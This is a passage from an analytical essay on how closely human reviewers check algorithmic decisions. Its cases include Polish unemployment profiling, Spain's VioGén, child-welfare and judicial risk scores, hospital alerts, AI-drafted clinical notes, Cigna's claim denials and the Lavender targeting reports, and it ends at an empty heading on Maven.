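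Counsellors could change the profile but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing changes in 0.58% of all profiling cases. The same researchers later put corrections at below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which is compatible with the 0.58% rate. The average counsellor had 234 clients in 2014, so if each client was profiled once, that rate comes to between one and two changes per counsellor.

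Counsellors had nothing more to do if they agreed with the program, but had to type a justification if they disagreed. The ministry could inspect the justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most lasted no more than four minutes in 2015. Writing even a short justification would have taken up a good part of that time, and the counsellor would have done this extra work for the client's benefit.

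Automation bias doesn't fully explain the low override rate, because many counsellors distrusted the program. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, so they worked around it instead. They could do this because they decided how to put each question and which preset answer fitted the reply. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for clients with no address. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that some clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to what the client wanted.

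If a counsellor picks answers that produce the profile they have in mind, the log records agreement with the system, so the 0.58% override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results. This hidden discretion was still a poor substitute for oversight, because clients couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and nobody reading the log could tell a considered choice from a careless one.

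No one could have calculated a catch rate for this program, because there were no correct classifications to compare its results with. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide people into groups of preset proportions, without estimating their chances of finding work. In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled against the way the government had regulated the data used in profiling, and the government withdrew the program in 2019.

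### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer answers a questionnaire and the software calculates a risk level, which determines the protection the woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the protection ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the level by hand if they think the danger is greater.

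Journalists and researchers often report that police accept VioGén's result 95% of the time. One source is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. Reports usually give the percentage without the number of assessments it is based on. Police had made more than three million assessments by 2018, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018). If officers had changed 5% of them, they would have made about 150,000 changes.

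Eticas also describes the figure in two ways, as the share of risk scores left unaltered and as the share of officers who chose not to alter them. The two shares can differ widely. In Poland, counsellors left 99.4% of profiles unchanged, but only about half of the counsellors had never changed one.

The figure is also old. The thesis describes police working under rules that Spain has since rewritten three times. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025) replaced a 2019 protocol, which had replaced one from 2016. Officials were still giving a figure of about 95% in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. They may have counted again or repeated the old number.

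The investigation also found that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received one of those two ratings. Even combined with the 95%, these figures don't show that officers approved thousands of wrong scores. A low rating is a probability, and it can be right on average even though 14 women in 100 come to harm. The 98 cases include only women who died, so they leave out anyone who survived because an officer had raised her risk level.

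Changing a score doesn't prove that an officer checked it. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén gave a woman who had reported her husband a rating of "low risk". The officers made no further inquiries and classed her risk as "not appreciated", the lowest category. A log that compared the two ratings would have recorded the change as a human override. In 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

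### A fault that showed the wrong scores

Officials' responses to wrong scores are more informative than how often they agree with scores overall. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to observe those responses.

Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, the tool showed wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

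Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 18 out of 20, but the correct score is 18 for one and 7 for the other. Workers who rely only on the displayed score will investigate both kinds of family equally often. If workers investigate the second kind less often, they must be using other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) notes that this held even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

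The fault resembled a test with planted errors, except that the workers were handling real families and didn't know anyone would study their decisions. The workers' response is among the best evidence that reviewers can resist a machine's mistakes in ordinary work. But the affected families weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also influenced the decisions. And although the workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may still have followed many of them.

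A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The gap was 9% with workers making the decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm. Workers therefore changed the outcome, although a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that they chose the right families to investigate.

Discretion can also widen such a gap. Lee and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on Kentucky, which introduced a recommended default for bail decisions based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

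### Judges who stopped using the scores

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected did not appear.

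Judges may have accepted the scores and still been lenient towards the young. A judge can think that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and that youth is a reason for a shorter sentence. The gradual decline is harder to interpret, because judges may have learned where the tool was weak or drifted back to old habits.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. They also show why ignoring the scores may do little harm. For six pretrial tools, the usual measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. It measures the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to one who does not. There is still little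 evidence on when overriding such tools makes decisions better or worse.

### A trial with one judge

Observational records can't show what judges would have decided without a score. To find out, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge set conditions for releasing people before trial. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, only in even-numbered cases. Across 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

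A judge who ignores the score could produce this result, and so could one who reads it carefully and finds that it matches what they already thought. The trial was also fairly small, with about 945 cases in each group, so a difference of three or four percentage points in a yes-or-no decision could easily be due to chance.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object more fundamentally that the trial treats each case as independent even though the same judge decided all of them. A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that is available only half the time. Or the judge may learn from the scores and apply that learning to cases without scores, which would make the two groups look alike even though the tool had changed both.

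In the simplest of their models, a judge starts following the score once the share of past cases that came with one exceeds a threshold τ:

J = 1 if (cases with a score) / (all cases so far) > τ, and J = 0 otherwise,

where J is the probability that the judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. If τ is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find no effect. If the court then provides it in every case, the judge will follow it every time. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less after seeing too many high-risk warnings or too many mistakes. These are possible explanations, and nobody has shown that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways. Testing them would require many judges, with some seeing the score more often than others.

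### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues varied the score itself. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, predicting the chance of admission. The researchers built two models with about the same overall accuracy, using the same kinds of information but slightly different historical data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

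This let them measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity, which is

P(admitted | higher score shown) − P(admitted | lower score shown)

for the same group of applicants. If officers admitted everyone above a cut-off score, the difference would be large among applicants whom the two models placed on opposite sides of it. If officers ignored the scores, it would be zero. Lee and colleagues found little evidence of any difference on average, even among applicants about whom the models disagreed substantially.

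The officers were clearly not rubber-stamping the scores. They also read essays and recommendation letters that the models did not use, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. But the experiment doesn't show that their judgement was good. An officer who weighs a score sensibly against everything else and one who never looks at it may both have a sensitivity close to zero. The method suits admissions, where people disagree about what a correct decision would be, but for the same reason it can't measure how many mistakes officers caught.

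### Better choices without obedience

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a child protection trial that also followed what happened to the children. It took place in an American county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and chose about 30% of them. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports in the trial, the team could consult a tool that scored, from 1 to 20, how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Using the tool was voluntary, and teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

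Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. They also did slightly better on an index of conditions that often result from abuse or neglect. The teams shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

The tool did not make workers more likely to investigate high-scoring children, so an auditor who saw only scores and decisions might have concluded that it made no difference. The meeting notes suggest that it changed what the teams discussed. With the tool, they talked more about family structure and recent changes in circumstances, and the gains were concentrated in complicated reports. The score drew on a family's past records, which workers could already look up but had to search through. Grimon and Mills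 think the score saved workers effort in reconstructing a family's history, so they could put more into judging the new allegation in light of that history.

The teams may also have been judging how much a visit would help a child, whereas the tool scored the child's risk. A child can remain at high risk even after an investigation, so the children with the highest scores aren't always those a visit would help most. A worker who investigates a child with a score of 9 before one with a score of 17 may therefore be making a better choice, even if both scores are accurate.

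The results on race are less certain. Workers with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, bringing the rate closer to that for other low-scoring children, without a detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also halved, although these changes were not statistically significant.

The trial randomised access to the tool, so it is strong evidence that the tool helped the people using it. It didn't directly test whether those people improved on the algorithm, which is what matters for oversight. That would have required a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated this comparison statistically and found that workers with the tool would probably do better than the algorithm alone. This is plausible given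 what the workers knew, but it depends on assumptions that the random assignment doesn't guarantee.

### Why some officials depart from the score

| Setting | Evidence on agreement | What the official knew beyond the score | Cost of departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish employment offices | 0.58% of profiles changed | Impressions from an interview of about five minutes | Written justification, logged change |
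| Spanish police | About 5% of risk levels changed | The woman's account and the officer's inquiries | Possible blame if she is harmed |
| Allegheny hotline | Workers followed wrong scores less often | Details of the call and the family's history | A supervisor's approval in some cases |
| University admissions | Almost no response to a different score | Essays and recommendation letters | None built into the process |
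| Child protection trial | No rise in investigations of high-scoring children | The current allegation and the team's discussion | None; consulting the tool was voluntary |

Independent information probably matters most to whether staff override a program, but meeting the person concerned isn't enough. Polish counsellors interviewed every client, then had to turn what they heard into answers for the program. The ministry kept the program's formula secret until a court ordered its disclosure in 2016, which must have made it harder for counsellors to know what the program left out. The social workers in the trial had an obvious reason to depart from the score, because they knew that it covered only past records and that the new allegation was theirs to judge.

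The time available does not clearly separate these cases. The child protection teams also had only minutes for each report, but they divided the work, with one person looking up records while another took notes. A Polish counsellor handled the conversation, the form and any justification alone. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers question VioGén less when their workload grows, which fits the queueing models.

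A requirement to justify overrides discourages them but doesn't always prevent them. Allegheny's workers overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission. Asking a supervisor may be easier than leaving a written record for a ministry, especially if the supervisor knows the work and can be persuaded. Poland's ministry also asked counsellors to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the system.

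The settings also differ in whether the program set a default, which affects the records themselves. In Poland and Spain, the program proposed a category that stood unless someone changed it. In the admissions office and the child protection trial, there was no default, so officials had to make their own decision whatever the score was. People may think harder when they can't finish a case by leaving the machine's answer in place. Comparing five settings can't separate this explanation from the others, because the settings also differ in country, profession and stakes. Agencies that agree to a randomised trial may also be better run than most. A fairer test would keep the same office and program, and require a written reason for every decision in half of the cases and only for overrides in the other half.

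## Hospital records on alerts, triage and AI-drafted text

Hospital software defaults to the doctor's plan when it shows a prescription warning, and to the program's text when it drafts a reply to a patient. In both cases, the doctor needs only one click to go ahead. Clinicians override most warnings and leave most drafted text in visit notes unchanged. Either habit can make review nominal, because a doctor can dismiss a correct warning or sign a wrong draft without thinking about it.

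### Drug alerts

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If it finds a conflict, it pauses the order and displays a warning. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, usually by picking a reason from a list.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%. For allergy alerts, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates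 between 46% and 95%.

Many overrides are correct. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), researchers examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Such judgements vary widely between studies. Poly and colleagues list two studies of intensive care units in which experts considered 83% and 94% of allergy overrides appropriate. For interaction overrides, the figures were 0% and 84%. That gap probably reflects the experts' criteria and the hospitals' choice of alerts as much as the doctors' decisions.

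A study of one hospital shows why doctors override so many allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed the 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, while the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues presume that these patients tolerated the drug and suggest that the hospital could suppress at least half of its alerts, but the records don't establish that the patients had no reaction.

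So many irrelevant warnings encourage alert fatigue, which also affects how doctors respond to the few that matter. Physicians in Alabama said they often anticipate an alert and choose a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. If they had weighed each warning, the two rates would probably have differed more, unless nearly all the serious warnings were false too.

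A high volume of alerts makes this worse. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals whose systems generated 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, often without recording a reason. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses described their own behaviour, and busier wards may differ in other ways, so the study is only weak evidence that the alerts were the cause.

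Clinicians don't dismiss every kind of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so five years of alerts did not make prescribers less likely to accept them. The published counts imply that they accepted about 96% of warnings for patients with no record of taking such a painkiller before, and 40% for those with one. They seem to have used the patient's history to decide.

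An override doesn't prove that a doctor ignored the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert and then order an ECG or stop one of the drugs. The log records this as an override even though the doctor acted on the warning.

Patient outcomes are a better test, but only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate was compatible with anything from 44% lower odds of harm to 34% higher, so it does not rule out a useful benefit.

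### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals run inside their record software, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. By August 2025, 731 American hospitals were using its second version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in advance. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and missed 16. It also flagged about 163 patients who did not develop sepsis, so 13% of the flagged patients developed it.

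Staff may see many more alerts than that, because one patient's score can exceed the threshold repeatedly. If every high score counted as an alert, Michigan's staff would have to evaluate 35 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

| Health system | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | Median head start over clinicians, when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
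| University of Michigan | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The head start in the last column is the time between the alert and the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. An alert needs this head start to be useful, and alerts from the model's first version often lacked it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that in two county emergency departments, the median alert came zero minutes before the patient met the definition of sepsis. A doctor already treating the patient has no reason to act on such an alert.

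Hospitals can reduce the burden by muting alerts for some hours after the first, but this can also mute an important alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of the model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area without showing staff the scores. They counted 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the model's accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms muted later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. The Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, while the four health systems had adapted it to their own patients, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

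Neither study measured how often staff acted on the alerts or whether patients did better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports both for a different model, COMPOSER. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without acknowledging them, and in more than half of the acknowledgements, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. Their responses did not change over five months.

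A click promising to act on an alert does not show that the patient was treated. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* reports that emergency department staff followed up on 38.2% of pages about missing steps in sepsis care. But at the hospital that used the COMPOSER model, 9.49% of sepsis patients died in hospital while it was running, compared with an expected 11.39% without it.

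The expected figure is a statistical projection with a range of 9.79% to 13.00%, so some other change at the hospital could explain part or all of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that all the evidence it reviewed on sepsis models and deaths comes from non-randomised studies. In one of these, patients whose care team confirmed an alert within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of dying. But teams probably respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the shift is well staffed, and both affect survival. Other clinical tools have stronger evidence, such as the Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews.

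Nurses may have kept responding to COMPOSER because they saw an alert only once or twice a month. The Alabama prescribers received an average of 11 allergy alerts for each patient who triggered any. We can't conclude that alert volume explains the difference, because the two hospitals differ in too many other ways, but the contrast shows that clinicians don't inevitably stop responding to alerts.

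### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many patients now send their doctors questions through an online portal. In hospitals that use AI drafting, a language model reads the message, sometimes along with part of the patient's record, and puts a draft reply in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can send the draft as is, edit it or write a new reply.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). On average, they failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

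Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by Epocrates. That is seven to nine of the 20 physicians per draft. But 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, so at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. In a log that recorded only whether a physician had changed the text, they would have looked like careful reviewers.

The experiment was small, and the doctors had no real patients to worry about. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made errors easier to find than they would be among hundreds of good drafts.

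Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to accept AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. The drafts were usually longer than the clinicians' own replies, and the time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians would never have used the faulty drafts in the simulation, so it doesn't show that two thirds of such drafts reach patients in practice. But the edits in the pilots don't prove that clinicians checked the drafts carefully, since a doctor may shorten a draft without questioning its facts.

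Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal messages. The AI drafts often ran too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and skipped follow-up questions that a doctor would have asked. A doctor reviewing a draft can delete an irrelevant detail in a second, but has to think about the patient's problem to notice a missing question.

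### AI-written visit notes

An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, works out who said what, and writes a note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to read the note, correct it and sign it.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts for errors and found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and misused or misattributed parts of the conversation in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft contained an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan, and another contained a false statement that the patient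 had diabetes.

Editing data were available for 960 notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of the words, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of 141 British GPs who use such tools, 41% said they correct nearly all their notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

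There is little evidence on how much time AI-drafted text saves clinicians. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports about 30% less documentation time per visit in one clinic's first evaluation. In simulations cited in *For the record*, a 2026 review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Any time saved could come partly from checking less rather than typing less, and total documentation time per visit doesn't separate the two.

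### Fluent text and missing facts

A sepsis score is a single claim, and a nurse who doubts it can check the patient's temperature and blood pressure. People can still defer to a wrong number, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did, but they know what to check. An AI-drafted visit note may contain dozens of claims, and the doctor has to compare each one with a conversation that may have taken place hours earlier.

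Smooth writing also removes a clue that people normally rely on, because clumsy text often comes from someone who is confused. Some AI errors are still obvious, as when the cardiology clinic's Dutch-language scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). But *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes errors that read naturally, such as turning a doctor's question into something the patient reported, or listing a symptom the patient had denied. The review suggests that doctors may check a note less closely when it sounds like a colleague's work.

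Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the doctor has to remember what the note leaves out, and reading a plausible summary may make that harder. They were the most common error at UC Davis, where one draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The true rate may be higher than 18%, because the physicians relied on memory and typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them.

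Sometimes an AI-drafted note is missing a fact that the doctor never heard. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made mistakes, including nine omissions. One AI scribe carried six of the omissions into its notes and the other carried seven. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's statement that they didn't hear well. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language couldn't restore that statement, however carefully they read the note.

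### Whether light editing means good drafts

A doctor who changes few words may have received a good draft. At UC Davis, physicians found no errors in 68% of the drafts they assessed, so leaving 14.9% of notes unedited could have been reasonable. Small edits can also be important, since a doctor can correct a dangerous dose by changing a single digit.

Heavy editing is equally ambiguous as evidence of oversight. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they edited drafts to correct errors, but also to satisfy billing rules and the conventions of their specialty. A doctor could therefore rewrite a third of a note to meet billing rules and still miss a wrong diagnosis.

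If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot contained a potentially serious error before review. The editing data don't show how many of these errors the physicians corrected. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the share of unedited notes over time to spot changes in vigilance, but that share would also rise if the software improved.

To find out how many of the AI's errors doctors catch, someone other than the treating doctor would have to compare the recording, the AI draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. Suppose 100 drafts contain 40 errors. Doctors who leave four in the signed notes have caught 90% of them, while doctors who leave 30 have caught 25%. The first group could have changed only 3% of the words and the second 30%, so the amount of editing doesn't show how many errors were caught. The auditor would need to count omissions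 separately and look for errors that the doctors introduced. Repeating the audit after several months would show whether doctors check less as they get used to the software.

*For the record* cites research on an older technology, speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors may catch fewer of the errors in AI-written notes, because speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that look out of place, while a language model can leave out a symptom and still produce a note that reads well.

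## Leaked records and insider testimony on seconds per decision

How much a doctor edits a draft doesn't show how closely the doctor read it. The time spent reading is another clue, but organisations rarely publish it. The best-known figures come from leaked documents and former reviewers, and the organisations usually dispute them.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters had seen an internal spreadsheet that listed how many cases each of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who review claims, had handled. The column was headed "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors said these cases were all denials. The average time also came from company documents, but the article doesn't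 explain how Cigna measured it.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Three doctors made at least 264,000 of them. The busiest denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed, or roughly an hour per working day.

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system reviews claims for tests that patients have already had. Software compares the test and diagnosis on each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts that test. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. The patient then gets a letter with the doctor's signature, stating that the test was not medically necessary. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which is 0.2 seconds per claim.

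Before PxDx, a nurse would screen a doubtful claim and a medical director would review it. Former executives said that denying a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. By the break-even formula, such a review wasn't worth its cost, so Cigna paid many small claims without reading them, and PxDx let it deny them the same way. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. They expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

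Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients who did appeal. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor appears to have consulted the records and still reached the wrong answer, so longer reviews would not have prevented every bad denial.

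Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. Although a denial can leave patients with the bill, Cigna says it never stops them getting treatment, because the software checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them.

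If PxDx only catches wrong codes, as Cigna says, a second per claim may be enough. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, also reject wrongly coded claims automatically, but not on medical grounds. Cigna's letters gave medical grounds, and many states require a doctor to review such denials. Cigna's explanation therefore makes the short review time easier to defend, but the purpose of the doctor's signature less clear.

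Neither side has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. In a letter to Cigna about the system, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers pointed to denials of treatments that need the insurer's approval in advance. About 80% of appeals against those denials succeeded, according to ProPublica. That figure doesn't show how often PxDx denials were wrong, because those decisions did not go through PxDx and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

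Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. At this stage, Courthouse News explains, a judge decides whether the allegations are plausible, not whether they are true. Three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their claims. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. The other three plaintiffs could continue with claims under another part of federal benefits law and under California's unfair competition law.

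In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), filed later that month, the patients still alleged mass denials "without meaningful medical review". The court had not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. A denial letter signed by a doctor gives patients little evidence of an algorithm's role, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that plaintiffs in such cases struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim when the insurer denies using one.

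### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him anonymously. In the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine. The source added that they would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

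The 20 seconds is therefore one person's recollection of their own routine early in the war, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds is an average from company documents. The source's account of the check is more informative than its length. Hamas's fighters are men, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Checking the target's sex could catch that kind of error, but not a male civilian whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter, however long the officer took.

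According to Ynet, sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and put the system's accuracy at 90%, after which the army approved it for wide use. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people on its list would not have been militants even by the army's own criteria. The sample doesn't show how many of those 100 the officers removed. Ynet also quotes an intelligence officer who said that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets. That pressure gave officers little reason to look for grounds to remove a name.

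In a reply to the Guardian, which had published the same testimony, the IDF (the Israeli army) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

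Part of this reply is compatible with the testimony, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The army didn't say how long examinations took. The two accounts conflict on whether the software judged who was a militant. The Guardian later reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas during earlier fighting. The lecture makes the army's denial harder to accept in full, though it doesn't confirm the account of 20-second reviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

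### Maven and the 2026 strikes on Iran

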